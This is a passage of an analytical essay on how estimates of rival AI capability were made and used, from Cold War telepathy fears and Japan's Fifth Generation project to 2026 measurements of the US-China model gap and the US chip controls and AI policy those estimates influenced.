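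American interest in Soviet telepathy came later. Two RAND analysts concluded that, if paranormal phenomena existed, Soviet research was more likely than American research to lead to practical uses. According to Scientific American's *U.S. and Soviet spooks studied paranormal powers to find a Cold War advantage*, the analysts admitted that their Soviet evidence was a "somewhat impressionistic" sample plus unreliable reports from Western visitors. In the 1970s the CIA paid for parapsychology research at the Stanford Research Institute in California. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room* describes a Soviet claim circulating at the time, that a mother rabbit aboard a submarine could act as a telepathic receiver and the crew would surface for orders when she showed distress. Despite the absurdity of this claim, Sidney Gottlieb, a CIA official, wanted the Pentagon's research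 agency to consider supporting the Stanford work.

If Soviet claims were the reason the CIA began paying for research, a false report of American telepathy research helped to start real American research. The order of events fits, and CIA officials clearly knew of the claims, but this is weak evidence of why they first spent the money, so the last step in this possible loop is doubtful. No one in the West could measure the Soviet effort either. The columnist Jack Anderson reported that the Soviets were outspending the United States on such research by "at least 70-to-1", while Ebon doubted that anyone even in the Soviet Union knew the total.

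### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was open to foreign visitors from the start, and Western governments could read its detailed plans. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the project in 1981 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason about knowledge as well as process data. Programmers would give such a machine facts and rules, and it would work out what followed from them, an approach called logic programming. The engineers planned to speed this up by having many processors work at once.

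Kazuhiro Fuchi, an engineer from a government laboratory, ran the project from a new institute in Tokyo called ICOT. He borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from Japanese computer companies for three years each. The project's main ideas were Western. Logic programming came from Marseille and London, and a method of organising parallel machines came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

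The most influential account of the project in English was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had helped pioneer expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists in fields such as medicine. He and McCorduck predicted that these systems would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised an effort like Japan's. A passage in *Creative Computing* (1984) compared the Japanese to Henry Ford, improving on other people's hand-built machines and then mass-producing them.

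John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, the programming language that American AI researchers used, was more sceptical in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He thought the Japanese would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, a straightforward engineering task, but that the larger goal of intelligent machines required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, the answer was "no-one". He complained that Western scientists were using the project to spur their governments with talk of a battle that only one computer industry could survive.

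### How Japan helped to sell Strategic Computing

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its origins are unusually clear because *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history based on interviews and DARPA's papers, compares the successive drafts of the proposal.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first draft of the plan in September 1982, before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the request by pointing to Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He noted that Japanese companies had taken only a decade to overtake American ones in memory chips. The next draft, written in May 1983, described the Soviet Union as the threat.

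DARPA finished the public version, *Strategic Computing* (1983), that October, and estimated that the programme would cost about $600 million over its first five years. *Strategic Computing* opens with military needs. In one example, an air-defence radar is tracking four aircraft when they suddenly fly off in different directions. The radar follows the middle of the group until it has lost all four, and technicians need several days to reprogram it. The agency promised an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

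The programme's plan and cost stayed much the same when its planners changed the rival they cited to justify it, which suggests that they wanted it for other reasons. Kahn thought that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left American computer scientists short of money, and that several lines of research were ready to produce results. His superior Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted practical weapons and saw a chance to tie the work to President Reagan's military build-up.

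Congress cared more about Japan. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and recommended DARPA, whose computing office had funded his research for years, as one of the agencies to lead the American response. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little". But in April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended that it spend more than the $50 million it was requesting for the first year.

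Cooper and Kahn had come back from Japan thinking that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical approach. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" and that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. Reagan signed the budget on 8 December 1983.

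DARPA's leaders privately had a fairly accurate assessment of Japan but used an alarming one in public. But Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was genuinely and particularly worried by the Japanese project. Still, the alarm mostly helped people win money for research they already wanted to do. If DARPA had never mentioned Japan, Kahn would still have proposed the programme, though Congress might have given him less.

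### The other programmes

In January 1983 American microelectronics and computer companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company in Austin, Texas. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting the damages companies risked under competition law when they did research together.

The New York Times described MCC as a response to the Fifth Generation, but the companies had more immediate reasons to copy Japanese methods. Japanese companies were already taking their memory chip market, helped by earlier joint projects between government and business. The Fifth Generation was also one of three Japanese national computer projects listed in a Los Alamos briefing from January 1983, held in the files of the CIA (1983). Another was a $200 million plan to build a very fast conventional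 computer by 1989. A company that had ignored Feigenbaum could still have decided that it needed partners.

Europeans heard about Japan's Fifth Generation project directly, at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Japan invited Britain to take part, and a British delegation of officials, academics and businesspeople attended. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that government delegations concluded that Japan organised industrial research better than Europe did and might come to lead the world in computer products. The European Commission responded with its ESPRIT programme, and Britain with the Alvey Programme, which supported research on information technology, including expert systems.

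In Treleaven's account, the lasting result was a new way of working. Before the conference, European companies and universities had little contact, even within one country. Afterwards, governments usually funded the field through joint research at an early stage, before companies had products to compete over. His own university, University College London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven was writing for an evaluation of the Japanese project, which may have led him to overstate its influence. But he had seen these changes himself, and they don't depend on whether the Japanese machines worked. The Europeans had learned how Japan organised research, and this part of the assessment was accurate.

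### What the programmes produced

DARPA spent $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, according to figures Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. The programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA cancelled the unmanned vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The naval project produced two working planning systems, and researchers met or exceeded their targets for recognising speech and processing ordinary language. One program for planning military transport was so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that supporters said it had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI. The programme also helped show that computers with very large numbers of processors were practical. By the late 1980s its managers had quietly dropped machine intelligence and moved to high-performance computing.

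The Japanese project ended in much the same way. Watkins, in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992 that it was "fizzling to a close". The computer industry had moved in a different direction, and Japanese companies did not want the technology. MITI offered the software free, even to foreigners, but Tech Monitor noted that it would be of little use unless somebody paid to adapt it to ordinary computers.

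The engineers built what they had set out to build, including a machine with 512 processors that the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, describes as part of the largest and fastest system of its kind. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". But he thought it was too early to judge basic research this way, and he called the project "an outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software. McCarthy's 1983 forecast had therefore been about right, since the parallel machines worked but nobody found a way to make them intelligent on schedule.

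### Whether Japan responded

There is no sign that the Western programmes sped up the Japanese one. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* (1983) reported a government commitment of $450 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million. The two dollar figures are close only because the yen had risen sharply in the meantime. At the 1983 rate of roughly 240 yen to the dollar, ¥54 billion was worth about $225 million, half of what Time had reported. The reported commitment may have been inflated or optimistic, so the gap doesn't prove that Japan cut back. But a government racing to stay ahead of DARPA would be unlikely to spend less than foreigners expected.

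Kahn's justification, that Japan would outspend the United States five to one on AI, proved badly wrong. DARPA's programme alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project it was supposed to answer, even at the exchange rate more favourable to Japan.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck could argue that their forecast failed because people acted on it. They had warned that the United States would fall behind unless it made an effort. It made one, and its lead over Japan in AI and software grew over the next decade. Roland gives some of the credit to Strategic Computing and some to MCC, the chip and computer manufacturers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry, which drove progress in computer graphics. He also notes that some of the programme's supporters believed the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach before the United States did anything. If they were right, Japan would not have taken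 the lead even without the book.

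## How a rival's AI progress is measured and ranked

Unlike American analysts in the 1950s, who had to estimate Soviet forces from a distance, analysts of Chinese AI can often download the models and run them. They still disagree about how far China lags. Their 2026 estimates included 2.7 percent, three months, six to seven months and eight months, and some commentators said the lag had disappeared. Most of the disagreement comes from what the analysts tested and how they converted scores into time.

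### Votes on Arena

The figure of 2.7 percent for the gap between the top American and Chinese models comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report uses data from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A formula like the one for chess ratings turns the votes into a score for each model. In March 2026 the highest-scoring American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The gap of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

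The percentage means very little, because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have produced scores of 503 and 464, with a gap of 8.4 percent. The 39-point gap is meaningful, however, and under the standard chess rating formula it implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". For everyday questions, a 56 to 44 split supports that. But the gap was only 5 points in February 2025, so on this measure the American lead grew over the following year.

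Differences in Arena scores can also be expressed as time. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress, which sounds much larger than 2.7 percent.

### Turning scores into months

A rival's "months behind" figure is the time between the leader reaching a score and the rival matching it. To estimate it from a score gap, an analyst divides the gap by the leader's speed. A three-point gap equals three months if the leader gains one point a month, and one month if it gains three. If the leader speeds up from one point a month to three, a rival that stays three months behind will see the gap grow from three points to nine.

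The three-month estimate for late 2026 comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026). He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. For each open-weight model, he looked back from the day its weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

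On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days with no change in Kimi's score, because every day without a new release adds a day. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot was already offering Kimi through its own apps on 24 October, the day it announced the model. Counting from that date gives a lag of 53 days.

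Another difficulty is that companies release models weeks or months apart, so scores rise in steps and a rival's score usually falls between two of the leader's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to measure the time gap. Measuring back to the leading model just above the rival's score underestimates it, and measuring back to the one just below overestimates it. Scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores and measure back to that line.

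Scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how much the choice matters. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index.

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind.
- OpenAI's GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat, had scored 150 on 7 August 2025, more than eight months earlier.
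- A straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 in April 2026, reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, seven months earlier.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released the same week.

Epoch's own average lag for early 2026 was four months, or 8 index points. Epoch compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure is probably shorter because it is measured from the release of the first closed model to beat the open one, and that model usually wins by a few points.

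Some analysts compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by score. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so that ratio puts open models about 4.4 months behind. At the 3.9-month doubling time Mozilla found for open models, the same ratio would be a gap of only 3.1 months.

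Extending such trends into the future is risky. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin) looked back along the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, much as Raschka did, and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka happened to publish his calculation on the predicted day, when the best open model was still three months behind.

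### Testing by government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests on Chinese models. It borrows a method from school examinations that uses right and wrong answers to estimate both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50 percent when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

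CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

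DeepSeek's own published tests put the same model level with American models two months old. The two sets of tests differ in how hard they are and in who had seen them. On three mathematics contests, the scores were close because both models were near the maximum, with GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96 or 97. On two tests that are not public, GPT-5.5 was far ahead, scoring 79 percent to V4 Pro's 46 in abstract reasoning and 78 to 44 in rewriting programs in another programming language.

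CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps make its estimate more credible than the company's. But outsiders cannot inspect the private tests, and the size of the gap depends on CAISI's choice to weight five fields equally. Counting only mathematics would have shown almost no gap.

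Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

### Hacking, and the figures together

Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag covers only hacking. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking tests, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

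In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat smaller gap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
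| Stanford HAI | best American and Chinese models, users' votes | March 2026 | 2.7 percent, or about 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best open and closed models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| AISI | open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
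| Barry | open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last two rows do not contradict each other, because they describe different models and different skills. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi did about as well on simulated hacking exercises as an Anthropic model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. The lag on the general index at that point was 64 days. Maier reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it, so part of the difference may reflect the company's decision rather than a lack of skill.

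### What else shifts the answer

Most of these analysts compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company waits four months to release its best model and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the published gap will be four months too small.

Comparing open and closed models is also only an indirect way to compare China and the United States. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5, was ten points below its best Chinese model. Epoch AI compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models were three months behind closed ones in October 2025. Neither figure is a current estimate of the Chinese lag.

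Developers can also train their models for specific tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open ones were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Training on public test questions would produce this pattern, although the private tests may also cover skills in which open models are weaker.

Old tests stop distinguishing between good models, so analysts replace them, which makes it hard to compare results from different years. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides recent history into eras with their own tests and gives the best result in each era a score of 100. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index now combines ten tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on it, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model scores 337 on the company's Progress Index.

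Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. On Epoch's general index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Someone who thinks computing power decides the long-term outcome would see a large American lead, even though the scores suggest that users can do almost as much with either model today. Some price comparisons favour China. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a similarly capable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

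### Papers, patents and intelligence judgements

China often leads in counts of research output. The best known of these counts is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Its researchers collect the scientific papers published on each technology over five years, keep the most-cited 10 percent, and credit them to countries according to where the authors work. China led in 37 of 44 technologies in the first edition, in 2023, and in 57 of 64 in the 2024 update.

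Highly cited papers are a reasonable measure of a country's research strength, and perhaps an early sign of what its companies will be able to build. They are a poor measure of its AI products, because citations take years to accumulate and leading AI companies keep much of their best work secret. Patents have a similar weakness, since companies file them for legal and commercial reasons as well as to protect real advances. Counting finished models reverses the order again. In its chapter on research, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean.

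American intelligence agencies publish their view in the *Annual Threat Assessment*, an unclassified report that the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In the agencies' vocabulary, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 percent. That probability applies to the strategy's existence, not its chance of success. Readers could easily miss the distinction, much as readers in 1959 mistook what the Soviets "could" build for a prediction. The agencies draw on secret sources, so outsiders cannot check their reasoning as they can check Raschka's.

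### How these errors compare with the missile gap

Analysts in the 1950s lacked photographs of most of the Soviet Union. CAISI, by contrast, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Analysts today lack information about what companies do not release, including their private models, their training methods and the number of chips they own. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

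Training methods matter because a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If the accusation is true, Kimi's score partly reflects American progress and is a weaker guide to what Moonshot could do alone.

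Chinese companies have an incentive to boast, as Khrushchev did, and DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. But anyone with enough computers can check an open-weight model within weeks, whereas Khrushchev's missile claims went largely unrefuted for more than two years. Closed Chinese models are harder to check because outsiders can only send them questions.

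People who publish assessments also have motives. In a press release from NIST, which houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of an earlier CAISI test that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". He credited the president's AI plan for the evaluation. Others gain from alarm, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that outlets can reach more readers with the simple story that China will catch up. Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, says that open models have "caught up" on capability and price.

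Published assessments of China's AI progress changed quickly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best in Arena's tests of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, contrary to the usual view that it lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Before the end of the month, the British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was "significantly below" the newest leading models in hacking. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

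These estimates all had some basis. Historians could eventually count Soviet missile launchers, but AI capability has no comparable unit to count. No archive will ever show the true number of months that China was behind in 2026, and an analyst with a motive can pick a convenient figure without making a false statement.

### Whether rankings change the ranked

A ranking can affect a rival directly, before the home country spends any money. The best evidence for this direct response, d in the two-country model, comes from outside AI.

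From the mid-2000s, the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their laws made it to run a business. The Bank had no power over these laws. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons used media coverage and data on reforms to show that governments changed their regulations in response to being ranked, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. They also ran an experiment with American investment managers to test whether the rankings influenced investment decisions. Their main case was India, whose government campaigned for several years to climb the ranking and began ranking its own states. India rose from 142nd place to 63rd in five years.

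Governments had an incentive to influence the ranking directly as well as to change their laws. The World Bank abandoned its Doing Business index in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. Outside investigators found that the bank's leaders had pressed staff to revise China's figures in the 2018 edition, which kept China in 78th place when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th.

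*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews with deans and other staff to describe how American law schools responded to the yearly *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Some schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and some moved weaker students into part-time courses whose scores did not count. Past rankings also influenced later ones, because part of each school's score came from a survey of its reputation among lawyers and academics, and respondents who knew little about a school tended to rely on its previous rank.

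AI companies have responded to rankings in a similar way. In a 2025 study cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's rankings may partly reflect how well companies have adapted to Arena. Companies could test variants of a model privately, and training on additional Arena data improved a model's results on Arena-style tests. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to raise its rank and of training on test questions, though Meta disputed this. A developer that reacts in this way raises its score without making its model much more useful, as a law school did by moving students to a part-time course. The next assessment would then record the higher score as progress, even though it came mainly from the developer's response to the ranking.

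Doshi, Kelley and Simmons studied how governments respond to business rankings, but nobody seems to have shown that a government changed its AI policy because of its position in a national AI ranking. This would be difficult to show because only the United States and China compete for first place in AI, whereas their study could compare well over a hundred countries. A government can also climb a business ranking by amending a law, but that won't produce a better AI model by the following year. The business rankings show that governments care enough about a published rank to act on it, which makes a direct response to AI rankings plausible but doesn't indicate how large it would be.

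## How assessments of Chinese AI moved American money and policy

For AI, the evidence on k, the strength of the home country's reaction to an estimate, consists of American documents, budgets and rules since 2017, and the careers of the people who wrote them. It is fairly good for the controls on chip sales to China but poor for the largest sums, which private companies have spent.

### American readings of the 2017 plan

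In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in technology and defence noticed at once. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a contest at least as important as the space race, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

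A government may not be able to carry out its plans, and lower estimates of China's ability were available. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes, cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of Oxford that put China's AI capability in 2018 at about half the American level.

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The next year Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions and urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon then raised its annual AI budget request from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024.

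Esper's warning shows that officials cited China as a reason to spend more on AI, and the timing is consistent with that. But the Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, three months before China published its plan. The Pentagon would probably have asked for more AI money anyway, though perhaps not as much.

### The commission and the chip controls

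The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking machines.

The Pentagon did not get its five-fold rise, which would have brought its 2021 request to about $4 billion. It asked for less than half of that for 2024.

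Congress did subsidise American chip factories, as the commission had also recommended, providing about $52 billion through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. But Congress had authorised the subsidies in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, and a worldwide chip shortage had since forced carmakers to halt production. The commission had been sending Congress interim recommendations, which may have helped, but it was one of many advocates for the subsidies.

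Its influence is clearest on export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traced the main work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the NSCAI. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went on to advise the White House on technology.

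Three weeks before the controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went further than the NSCAI's advice to keep a lead of at least two generations in chips. Sullivan was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes the project as having the NSCAI's leaders and goals.

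This is stronger evidence of influence than exists for any other document here, but a government that already wanted to hold China back would naturally hire people who had argued for doing so. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from many American parts in 2019 and had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. The commission and its staff probably had more influence on how far the controls went and how soon they came than on whether the United States adopted any.

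The controls came the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the excitement over ChatGPT cannot have caused them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to officials' worry in 2021 and 2022 about anybody misusing advanced AI, which turned into a focus on China.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI met American intelligence officials in 2017, warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government money so that his company could keep up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". There is no public evidence of the Chinese project, and OpenAI's first billion came from Microsoft in 2019.

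The comparison reached a larger audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of a few months could be decisive (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. But he wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so.

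The essay's clearest effect was on private money. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund has more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Investors evidently believed him, and he now profits if governments and companies follow his advice.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Aschenbrenner could have influenced the recommendation, since he had already predicted a government AGI project. But people had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb for years, so the shared comparison is weak evidence that he did.

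Congress has not created such a programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the Energy Department's data to speed up scientific research. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The recommendation may have made that comparison more familiar, but AGI is not the mission's goal.

### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many Americans found alarmingly close to American models. On the same day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, later said that R1 had proved Trump right to revoke it, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

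DeepSeek cannot have caused that decision, which the Republican Party had promised in its platform the previous July. It also cannot have caused the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January, before most investors had noticed R1. Investors first responded to R1 by selling. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, because shareholders feared that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for American chips. A high estimate of the rival's AI seemed at first to be a reason for less American investment.

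The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, opens by describing an American race for "global dominance" in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) notes. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI.

OpenAI had submitted proposals in March, mentioning China more than 30 times by Transformer's count. It cited Chinese competition to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. The plan included the first two but not the copyright changes. Many other companies had asked for the same things, so the overlap doesn't show that OpenAI's submission was decisive.

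Officials' careers are again suggestive. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI developers and the military. On 21 January, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

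The Biden and Trump administrations both described a race with China, but they disagreed about chips. Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Sacks thought it was better for China to run its AI on American chips than to learn to make its own, and Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200. Either policy could have sped China up, the controls in the long run by pushing it to make its own chips, and the sales by giving it more advanced ones.

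### A narrower gap in 2026

By the summer of 2026, members of both parties were warning that the American lead in AI was at risk. At a June hearing they agreed on the need to preserve it (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Two weeks later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks said China was eroding it (Quaggin, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026). On 15 July Representative Brian Babin argued in the Washington Examiner that keeping the lead required smart policy, "not government control" (Babin, *Trump sees the China threat*, 2026).

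Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. Within a week, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, though Raschka's method later put Kimi K3 about three months behind. Chow was writing in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, a Chinese company that had also just released a new model. He wrote that Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

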